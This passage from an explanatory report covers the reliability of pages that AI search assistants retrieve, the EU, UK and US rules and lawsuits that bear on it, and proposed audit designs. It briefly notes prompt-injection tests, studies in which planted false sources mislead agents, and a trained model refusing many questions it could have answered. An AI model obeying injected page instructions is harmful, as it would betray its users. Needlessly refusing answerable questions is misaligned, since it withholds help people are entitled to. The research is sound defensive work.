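- 0 points for declining a question that it could have answered
- −0.1 points for a wrong answer

Some collections contained copies of a true claim and others contained copies of a false one, with the same wording apart from the answer, so the model couldn't learn to spot falsehoods by their style. In runs with eight false copies, it found the original passage 25.8% of the time after training, up from 7.1% before. Removing near-duplicates, which had not helped the untrained model, raised this to 36.2%, presumably because the trained model kept searching and could use the space the filter freed.

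The training led the model to refuse questions even when it had the evidence to answer them. It declined 27.8% of these questions, compared with 37.6% when the evidence was missing, so its refusals were only weakly related to whether it could have found an answer. Larger models may learn to tell the two cases apart better.

### When the true page is the exception

Most of these defences favour sources that are well known or agree with the majority, but a true page can be little known and disagree with the majority. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights rank an unknown source below an ordinary blog, which would penalise a new research group or a village newspaper. In the October 2025 study, credible sources supported only 53% to 67% of the assistants' statements about local claims, compared with 74% to 87% on other topics. Part of the gap may come from the ratings, because a careful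 local paper that nobody has rated can't count as credible. The researchers also warn that the ratings may reflect regional or cultural biases.

Models may also have trouble with sites of middling quality. Shah and Ozgur left such sites out of *The Synthetic Web* (2026) after pilot tests showed that models struggled to tell them from good and bad ones.

Reputable sites also make mistakes, and others repeat them. If eight respected newspapers print the same faulty agency report, the error will pass a credibility filter and win a majority vote among sources. Only tracing the report to the agency would show that all eight share one source, and even that wouldn't show that the source is wrong.

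Recent changes create a similar problem even when no source has made a mistake. On the day PayPal replaced its chief executive, almost every page about the company, including pages on its own website, named the old one. A majority vote would have chosen the outdated answer, and a credibility score would not have ruled it out. Comparing dates would help in that case, but it would favour the wrong answer when an old page is right and a new one repeats a rumour.

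No defence can supply a fact that the model doesn't know and no accessible page contains. Until someone investigated, filtering out every propaganda site that reported the death of the invented Danish pilot would have left chatbots with no information about him. Their best answer would have been that no reliable source confirmed the story, which was true but wouldn't have told the user whether the pilot existed.

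## Which rules and checks cover what a model retrieves?

At least two companies could have prevented GPT-5.6 Luna's wrong answer about PayPal's chief executive. PayPal had left an old article on its website, and OpenAI ran both the search and the model. As of early December 2026, laws in Europe, Britain and the United States cover parts of this process, but none of the main ones sets a minimum standard of reliability for the pages a model reads.

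### One company or several

Up to five parties control what reaches the user. The publisher writes a page and decides whether to let crawlers copy it. The index owner decides which pages to store, and the search service ranks them for each query. The model developer trains the model to write queries, open pages and weigh what it finds. The company that offers the product chooses the model and the search service, writes the model's instructions and decides how to display citations.

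Google handles every part of AI Overviews except publishing most of the pages they draw on. Other products divide the work between companies. Microsoft's Copilot has combined Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with models from OpenAI. Apple has agreed to use Google's Gemini in a new version of its assistant Siri, according to a news report cited by KGI (2026), a Georgetown University institute.

The company that offers a product can change how the model in it treats sources, as OpenClaw's software did with Gemini 3 Flash in the test by Chen and colleagues. A rule that applied only to search engines or only to model developers could miss such a change.

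### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search has been in this group since 2023. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", after OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users of its search function. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the group, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, so rival chatbots such as Claude and Perplexity were not in it at that point.

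OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce the "systemic" risks its service creates. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* includes among these risks illegal content and harm to minors, health, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

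Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, because the DSA treats the way algorithms select and amplify content as a cause of systemic risk. If they are right, the DSA comes closer than any other current law to regulating retrieval quality. But the assessment covers only large-scale risks, so a pattern of bad medical sources could qualify, but a wrong opening date for Bob Marley's museum would not. The audits check whether a company has met its duties under the DSA, and the DSA doesn't require auditors to measure how many answers are true.

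It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't seem to separate these functions, and that the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. If it doesn't, an answer could fall outside the rules because the model didn't search the web.

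Under the DSA, vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether AI Overviews reduce visits to news sites. In principle, a similar request could cover records of which pages ChatGPT received for each question. Outside auditors have never had these records, and nobody has yet tested whether regulators would approve such a request. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which may be of little use for studying ChatGPT because most of its conversations are private.

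### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to models as well as products. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

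None of these duties sets a standard for retrieved pages. The public summary covers training data, which normally doesn't include the pages a model reads while answering a question. The Commission's 2025 code of practice, written to help developers comply, names four systemic risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A planted news story might be relevant to harmful manipulation, but an outdated drug label would not be.

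The AI Act largely leaves search to the DSA. Its recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties, say a chatbot may count as a search engine under the DSA if it searches the web and combines the results. They also say a company that builds a model into a designated search engine is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding risk duties through its DSA assessment, unless significant new risks emerge. If a chatbot has too few users for the DSA's top group, its operator therefore has no systemic-risk duties under either law for the chatbot's choice of sources, although the model may still have to undergo the AI Act's tests.

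### Britain's requirements for Google

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set binding rules for companies with lasting power in a digital market. In October 2025, it designated Google as such a company in general search. In June 2026, it issued two sets of rules that cover Google's AI Overviews and its conversational search, AI Mode, for users in the UK.

The first set of rules, in the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, applies from December 3, 2026. Google must let publishers withhold content from its AI features without lowering their rank in ordinary search results. Publishers can withhold whole sections of a site now and single pages from March 2027. Google must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and explain what it does to "ensure and measure the factuality" of its AI features.

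Google has to explain how it measures factuality but doesn't have to publish the results. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains why the final guidance drops the draft's reference to factuality metrics. Google had objected that it would have to reveal sensitive information to competitors. The CMA accepted this concern and added that AI answers are probabilistic and can't always be completely accurate. It also found no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services, and thought publishing figures for Google alone could put it at an unfair disadvantage.

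The concern about fairness is partly valid, because readers couldn't compare Google's error rate with figures its competitors keep private. The point about probability is weaker, since an error rate is useful precisely because some answers will be wrong. The two large audits of AI Overviews also show how much such a figure depends on how it is measured.

The CMA also rejected a special complaints process for publishers whose work Google misattributes, because Google might have to handle complaints from a material share of several billion websites. It noted that publishers can withdraw the affected pages instead. Withdrawing a page protects the publisher's reputation, but could leave readers with worse answers if the page was one of few good sources on its subject.

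The second set of rules takes effect on December 17. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* requires Google to rank unpaid results, including those in its AI features, by "objective and non-discriminatory" criteria. Google can't consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has a commercial deal with it, has opted out of its AI features or has taken legal action against it. It must also apply the same criteria to its own services and other companies' services, except during a testing period of up to six months for new features.

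Ranking can be objective without favouring true pages. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* say that ranking should give users the most relevant and high-quality results, but don't define quality. Some businesses asked the CMA to tie "objective" to standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the word was clear enough. A system that ranked pages purely by similarity to the question would treat every publisher alike, but Wu and colleagues tested retrievers in this way and found that they could barely distinguish true passages from false ones.

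Google must publish its ranking criteria and policies in enough detail for publishers to spot discrimination. It must also give 15 or 30 business days' notice of major changes, depending on whether publishers can do anything to prepare. Google can leave out of these notices any information that would help people manipulate the results. This exception is reasonable because many people try to do so, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a change has improved the sources.

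Most of the rights in these rules belong to publishers. For example, if at least 50 publishers complain within 30 business days about the wider market effects of a major ranking change, Google has to report it to the CMA. A reader who received a false answer has no comparable process. Britain's Online Safety Act protects readers, and its regulator, Ofcom, has said it applies to AI tools that search several websites. But its duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, so they don't cover most factual errors.

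### Who is liable for a false answer?

Courts can hold a company responsible for a false answer without deciding whether the search or the model caused it. A regional court in Munich did so on May 28, 2026, after a Google AI Overview falsely said a publishing house ran subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law normally makes a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. But the court held Google directly liable because the overview combined its sources into a new text and contained claims that appeared on none of the cited pages. The court also rejected the argument that users should have checked the links.

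It is not entirely clear whether the ruling covers an overview that accurately repeats a false page. The court's point that Google composes and controls the text seems to apply there too, but its point about claims missing from the sources does not. Google said it would appeal, according to DW. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider a related case from a court in Hamm, which reached a similar result under unfair-competition law. The Munich court held that the AI Act didn't apply to the facts before it.

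American law may make a similar distinction. Section 230, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue that it doesn't protect content generated by AI. On that view, it doesn't protect a company whose chatbot invents an accusation, but the company might still try to claim protection for an answer that closely repeats a retrieved page. If that argument succeeded, the company would be on safer legal ground when its model repeated a source's false claim than when it misreported an accurate source, even though both answers would be false.

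The main American ruling so far doesn't settle which rules cover what a model retrieves. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements from its AI tools, including false claims that he had been accused of rape and had a criminal record. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware judge hearing the case refused to dismiss the suit on July 24. The judge accepted Starbuck's allegations as true for now but did not find Google liable. For the purposes of its motion, Google assumed that an AI output can be defamatory. It argued instead that Starbuck had failed to show damage, publication to other people, or "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it's true. Starbuck also alleges that the AI made up its sources, so the case is more about fabrication than about poor retrieval.

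In another suit, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers because the AI in Google Search falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). That ruling decides only which court will hear the case. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* counts at least six American defamation suits over AI answers in two years.

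These cases protect people and businesses from false statements about themselves. They offer little help with errors that damage nobody's reputation, such as an outdated statistic.

### Access to search data

Competition law affects retrieval by deciding who can use Google's data. In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In 2025, he ordered Google to share some of its index data, and some data about how people use its search engine, with qualified competitors. Google is asking an appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding, while the government wants stricter remedies. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9. The two sides also disagree about how to carry out the existing order.

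American publishers have had less success in using competition law against AI Overviews. Mehta ruled for Google in suits by the education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske, reasoning that their claims rested on an "expectation" and not on an agreement with Google, according to Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*

In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymised search data with eligible rivals. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that these include chatbots that search the web. Google has appealed, saying the order would expose private searches without enough anonymisation.

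Such data could help a rival find relevant pages more often, which would raise *r* in the first section's formula. It is less likely to raise *t*, the share of apparently decisive pages that are true, because people also search for and click on false stories.

### What companies test and publish

Some developers have written rules for how their models should treat sources. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for scepticism towards unreliable websites. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to treat instructions in web pages and other tool results as information, not as orders. Neither document reports how often the models follow these rules.

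The system cards that developers publish with new models often report tests of prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions meant to take control of the model. These tests matter for security, but their results are weak evidence of whether a model will believe a false page. In the study by Chen and colleagues, hidden instructions almost never worked, but false sources that agreed with one another often did.

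Developers also measure factual errors with and without search. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, did this for long answers. Such a comparison shows how much search helps, but not what limits it. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions right without search and 62% with it, and that the 20% also holds when a search fails. The two systems below would both produce these scores:

| | System A | System B |
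|---|---|---|
| Searches that find decisive evidence (*r*) | 60% | 90% |
| Right answers when they do (*u*) | 90% | 67% |
| Gain from perfect retrieval | 28 points | 5 points |
| Gain from perfect use of evidence | 6 points | 30 points |

System A is limited more by retrieval, and System B more by how it uses the evidence. To tell these two cases apart, an outsider would need to know which pages the model received or run an oracle test.

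Search companies publish general descriptions of ranking, such as Google's statement that its AI answers use the same index and ranking systems as ordinary search. During the CMA's consultation, Google also offered to publish a version of its internal policy on arranging the results page, along with an explanation of how it presents results fairly in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Both documents concern fair treatment of websites and would not show how often the chosen pages are right.

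### What remains uncovered

The table lists the closest rule for each way an answer can go wrong, and what that rule leaves out.

| Failure | Closest rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the decisive page | Britain's ranking requirement | How often searches find the answer |
| The search returns a false page | The DSA's risk assessment | Errors too small or scattered to be a systemic risk |
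| The model misuses a good page | The AI Act's tests for the most powerful models | Ordinary reading errors |
| The cited page doesn't support the answer | Britain's attribution requirement | A maximum or published error rate |
| The answer is false | Defamation and unfair-competition law | Errors that harm no particular person or business |

Coverage also depends on the company. Both of the CMA's requirements apply only to Google, so they don't cover Perplexity, which included risky sites in its answers more often than ChatGPT or Gemini did in Podqi's shopping test. Perplexity also wasn't in the DSA's top group when the Commission added ChatGPT.

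In published tests, researchers have measured retrieval separately from the use of evidence in systems they run themselves, but published audits of commercial products couldn't show whether a model had received a better page and not used it.

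## Should retrieval be overseen separately from the model?

Under separate oversight, an auditor or regulator would check which pages a search service supplies to AI models, separately from any test of the models. The case for this rests on five claims: many errors begin in retrieval, search results can change after a model is tested, outsiders can alter the web but not a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the search service and the model often belong to different companies, and companies can log what a model retrieves. Each claim is at least partly true, but together they are a better argument for checking retrieval as part of a wider audit than for checking it alone.

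### Many errors begin in retrieval

Suzgun and colleagues argue most directly that the quality of AI-delivered news depends less on the model's design than on how much a search index covers, how it ranks sources and how it handles different languages. They want evaluations to measure retrieval as well as overall accuracy. They still chose to test whole products, because users receive the output of the combined system. The BrowseComp-Plus experiments support their claim about retrieval for hard research questions. The evidence is weaker for news, because the figure of over 70% combines failures to find the right detail with failures to choose it.

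The main objection to separate oversight is that the model writes the queries and chooses which pages to open, so an audit of the search service would miss the model's part in retrieval. *What Drives AI Citations?* replayed questions through the developer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to see the searches behind the answers. Every page that ChatGPT cited came from its own search. But the model wrote new queries for every answer, and it added brands and favored websites that it had learned about in training. An auditor who sent the users' original questions to the same search service would have seen different pages.

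How well a search service performs can also depend on which model uses it. Suppose one model finds decisive evidence for 80% of questions with service X and 60% with service Y, while another model does the reverse. Both services average 70%, so an audit of the services alone would find no difference, although switching services could raise a model's rate by 20 points. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) suggests that such effects may be large. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 16% higher with OpenAI's own search tool than with a common search setup, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 42% lower with Anthropic's. The setups may also have differed in their prompts and search limits, so the pairing may not explain the whole gap.

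### Search results change, but a model test is a snapshot

Providers can update an index or a ranking formula without changing the model's name, a caveat Suzgun and colleagues attach to their own results. However, much of the apparent daily change is chance. For *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026), researchers sent Google the same 100 commercial queries three times a day on six days in July 2026. The AI Overviews for two identical requests on the same day shared only about two thirds of their cited pages. Each extra day between requests lowered the overlap by about one percentage point, and most of that decline came from one unusual day. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found that the sources in AI search answers varied about as much within a day as from day to day.

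Real change is easier to see over weeks. *What Drives AI Citations?* compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website in separate two-week periods. Counts from one period explained 40% of the variation in counts two weeks later, but only 14% ten weeks later. Some of this drift probably comes from the model's new queries rather than the index. For most subjects, auditors would therefore learn more by running an audit every month or two and repeating each question several times than by asking each question once a day. Breaking news is an exception because one new page can change an answer within hours.

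If answers stay accurate while their sources change, testing the finished answers may be enough. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that the links behind AI search answers changed considerably over time, but the answers covered much the same topics. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that repeated queries often retrieved different sources but produced similarly worded answers. Similar topics and wording don't show that the answers were equally accurate, because two nearly identical summaries of an earthquake can give different death tolls.

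An answer test can also miss errors if its questions are too general. In the medical audit by Agnoli and colleagues, 28% of the AI Overviews that passed a general check for factual errors still made a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had listed in advance. A model can also answer correctly even when its search is faulty. A model that remembered PayPal's former chief executive would have passed a test in February without finding any useful pages, then failed the same test in March.

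### Outsiders can alter the web

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a 15-day test in which researchers published 27 articles, some about a concept they had invented, and queried ten AI search platforms daily. The researchers deleted all the articles after day 11, but the Chinese chatbot Doubao kept citing the ones about the invented concept through day 15, and several other platforms also cited deleted articles. An audit of retrieval could measure how quickly a search service stops using withdrawn pages, which a test of the model alone would not reveal.

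Retrieval differs from a model's weights mostly in how quickly outsiders can influence it. A new web page can affect answers within days. Outsiders can also influence the weights by publishing text that developers later collect for training, as Waight's findings on Chinese state media suggest, but this has no effect until a new model is trained.

Overseers might respond to manipulation by asking search companies to publish how they choose sources, but manipulators could use the same information. Britain's rules for Google already take this risk into account. *What Drives AI Citations?* suggests that publishing general criteria would reveal little, because an industry already studies how to get pages cited. Consultants recommend adding FAQs, summary boxes and author details. Websites that did so received more citations, but among pages on the same website, none of these features made a significant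 difference. Pages whose title or best-matching paragraph was closer to users' questions did receive more citations, by about 15% for a typical difference in closeness.

A scammer can work out that technique without official disclosure. The exact signals that a company uses to detect networks of fake sites are more sensitive, because if the company published them, the sites' operators would know what to change. The company could show those signals to an auditor in confidence.

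### Different companies own the parts

*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) argues that engineers often wrongly treat search services as interchangeable. The study used the same model, prompt and page-reading software with three commercial services, Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. It warns that services with similar accuracy can differ in cost, speed and how they fail. A company that compared only the accuracy of the final answers could therefore choose a service with a serious weakness. If many products rely on that service, one audit of it could help them all.

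This argument is weaker for Google's AI Overviews, where one company controls the index, the ranking and the model. Separate rules for search and models could also encourage companies to move work to whichever has the looser rules. For example, a company could have the model re-rank the results if the rules for search engines were stricter. Making the company that offers the product responsible for the product's answers avoids this problem and gives the company a reason to check its suppliers. But it may not be able to diagnose an error if its search supplier won't disclose which pages it considered.

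### Companies can log what a model retrieves

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that providers record every retrieval step in a common format, which existing software can do. Each record would identify the pages the model received and how relevant the system rated them, so that customers and regulators could compare those pages with the ones the answer cited.

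The researchers' data show why the logs would need independent checks. In about 14,000 answers from spring 2025, the logs for OpenAI's GPT-4o models listed almost exactly the pages that the answers cited, and 7% of the cited pages were missing from the logs. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had removed other pages from the logs, although the model may also have recalled some web addresses from training. OpenAI now lets developers request the full list of consulted sources, but an auditor would still need a way to confirm that the list is complete.

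Even a complete log doesn't show which pages are right. Because groundedness was unrelated to accuracy in the medical audit, a regulator that set a groundedness target could get better citations without reducing errors. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) describes another gap, where an answer may accurately repeat a product review whose author earns a commission on sales. The citation supports the statement, but a reader may wrongly assume the review is independent. The paper proposes checking separately whether a source has an interest in the subject and whether the answer discloses it.

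Judging source quality is politically riskier. If search companies had to favour news outlets that a regulator scored highly, a government could make critical reporting harder to find without banning it. Even well-meant ratings can disagree. When Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews' sources with everything on the first page of results, two of three other credibility measures supported their finding that the overviews' sources were better, and the third showed no significant difference.

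An auditor can reduce this risk by checking whether a page gives the right answer to a specific question and publishing the evidence for that judgement, without rating the outlet. The auditor would still have some influence through the choice of questions, so several independent auditors would be safer than one official body. Agnoli and colleagues suggest holding AI Overviews to Google's existing standards for ranking health pages, perhaps by preferring academic and government sites. That is reasonable for drug doses, but preferring government sites would be dangerous for questions about a war or an election.

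### Three designs for oversight

| What the overseer tests | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole product | Measures the answers that users receive, with little access to internal systems | Can't show whether to fix the search or the model |
| Retrieval only | Can find missing and false pages in a service that many products use | Misses errors in reading and in how a particular model searches |
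| The whole product, plus its parts | Measures the result and helps explain it | Costs more and requires access to the parts |

The closest published match to the combined design is IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator. It recommends testing an application's answers first and then its components. Component tests help explain bad results, but the guide also recommends them when results look good, especially where errors would be serious.

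IMDA suggests testing retrieval by comparing the documents an application found with the ones it should have found, then checking whether its answer follows from the documents it received. This works well for a company chatbot that searches a known set of staff policies, but is harder on the open web, where nobody has a complete list of the right pages. When no such list exists, IMDA suggests having a language model judge the relevance of the results, but relevance scores can't show what the search missed or whether a relevant page is false.

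The guide draws on a testing programme involving more than 30 companies. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) concludes from that programme that testing only outputs may not be enough, and that checks inside the system become necessary for agents. Access was a problem even though the companies had volunteered. In Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*, one participant reports that it could not expose all its retrieval and agent systems to testers because of time limits and the need to protect intellectual property.

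### A worked audit

Like the two systems in the last section's example, the two invented products below are equally accurate but need different fixes. This example also allows for false pages, using the formula from the first section:

accuracy = *r*(*tu* + (1 − *t*)*s*) + (1 − *r*)*c*

| Quantity | Product A | Product B | Test that estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that find an apparently decisive page (*r*) | 70% | 95% | One model on several search services |
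| Share of those pages that are true (*t*) | 90% | 90% | One model on several search services |
| Right answers after a true page (*u*) | 96% | 80% | Several models on the same saved results |
| Right answers despite a false page (*s*) | 50% | 10% | Questions with known false pages |
| Right answers without a decisive page (*c*) | 20% | 20% | Saved results with the decisive pages removed |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | Questions to the finished product |

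Product A's accuracy is 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.5) + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.70. Finding an apparently decisive page every time would raise it by about 21 points, while using the pages perfectly would raise it by 6. The same improvements would raise Product B's accuracy by about 3 and 26 points. Product A therefore needs better searches, while Product B needs a model that reads more carefully and is harder to mislead. An audit of retrieval alone would favour Product B, although its users receive as many wrong answers as Product A's.

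To compare several models, the auditor saves a list of results for each question, including a page with the true answer, and gives every model the same list. Differences in accuracy then reflect *u*, not luck in searching. The auditor can estimate *c* by removing the decisive pages and repeating the test. *CITECHOICE* (2026) replays answers from fixed copies of sources in this way, without ever telling the model that the researchers are comparing documents.

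Agents make this harder because they write queries the auditor didn't anticipate. In their test of invented products, Chen and colleagues answered an agent's first search with saved results, matched later queries to the closest saved ones, and used live search when none was close enough. An auditor who copies this method should report how many searches used live results, since those could differ between models.

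The auditor runs each product's model with the product's own search service and with two others. Reviewers then check whether the search results include a page that appears to settle the question, which gives *r*, and whether that page is true, which gives *t*. *T-Search* (2026) also kept an agent fixed while changing its search service.

Running both models on all the services helps separate the model's contribution to *r* from the engine's. If Product A's model reaches 90% with another service, its current service is probably the problem. If it stays near 70% on all three while Product B's model reaches 95%, Product A's queries are more likely the cause. A mixed pattern would show that some models and services work badly together, which an audit of either part alone would miss.

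To test questions with known false pages, the auditor replaces the true page in the saved results with a false one and counts how often the model still answers correctly, which estimates *s*. A second version keeps the true page alongside the false one to test whether the model can choose between them. The false pages should stay inside the test system, because publishing them on the web could mislead real users even after the auditor deletes them. This test can't measure how often false pages appear in ordinary searches, so that has to come from *t* in the test with live search services.

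Finally, the auditor puts the estimates into the formula and compares the result with the finished product's accuracy. If the formula gives 70% but the product scores 60%, the separate tests have missed something, such as the effect of the product's instructions to the model. The final test should use the public version of the product. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that results could change with the search setting and with whether researchers used the consumer interface or developer access, though it studied only one family of models.

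A test with 500 questions would measure each product's accuracy to within about four percentage points. IMDA suggests 100 to 200 questions for a broad topic, which gives a margin of six to nine points. A test of that size can distinguish a 70% success rate from a 95% one, but it can't detect a small improvement.

With 500 questions and three repeats, testing the two products would take 3,000 runs for each of four tests: the saved results, the results without decisive pages, the false pages and the finished products. Testing the three search services would take 9,000 more. At an assumed 10 cents per run, the 21,000 runs would cost $2,100. Preparing the questions would cost more than the runs. The students who checked the BrowseComp-Plus evidence took about 24 minutes per question, so 500 questions would take 200 hours, or $10,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Checking the live results would add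 to this, and the auditor would have to replace questions as facts changed.

### Logs, incident reports and researcher access

Storing basic logs should be cheap for a large company. If the record for each page takes 100 bytes and a model receives ten pages per answer, a billion answers a day would produce one terabyte of records daily. Strauss and colleagues propose identifying each page by a hash, a short code calculated from its address or text. A hash of the text can confirm, without revealing copyrighted material, that a page hasn't changed, but if the page has changed, the hash can't show what the model read.

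Auditors would therefore also need copies of some pages. At an assumed 20 kilobytes per page, keeping every page would take 200 terabytes a day, but keeping those retrieved for a random 1% of answers would take two. Privacy may be a bigger problem than storage, because people's questions can reveal illnesses, debts and political views. The company would need to remove identifying details, limit access and delete the records after a fixed period.

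Full logs could also reduce the work of investigating errors. Liang and colleagues had a language model diagnose failed searches from the question, the wrong answer and the full log, without seeing the correct answer. The model's labels depend on a debatable way of assigning blame, so people would still have to check a sample of them.

Incident reports would help find errors that are too rare for a planned audit to catch. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA gives a figure of roughly 10,000, but that many would reveal at least one failure only about 63% of the time. A company could instead investigate serious errors that users report, then publish whether the search missed the evidence, returned a false page or found a good page that the model misused. At half an hour each, 1,000 reports a month would occupy about three full-time employees.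 But the reports couldn't provide an error rate, because people report only the mistakes they notice.

Researcher access would let outsiders check the company's own account. Without it, Xu and colleagues had to build their own software to collect AI Overviews, and spent considerable effort on a single 40-day snapshot. They call for interfaces built for auditing or agreements to share data, and for companies to publish performance targets for each subject. An allowance of 1,000 test questions a day, at the same assumed 10 cents each, would cost about $36,500 a year per research team. The company would also have to vet the researchers and protect its users' data and trade secrets. The audit could distinguish Product A from Product B only if researchers could also see the pages the model received but didn't cite.
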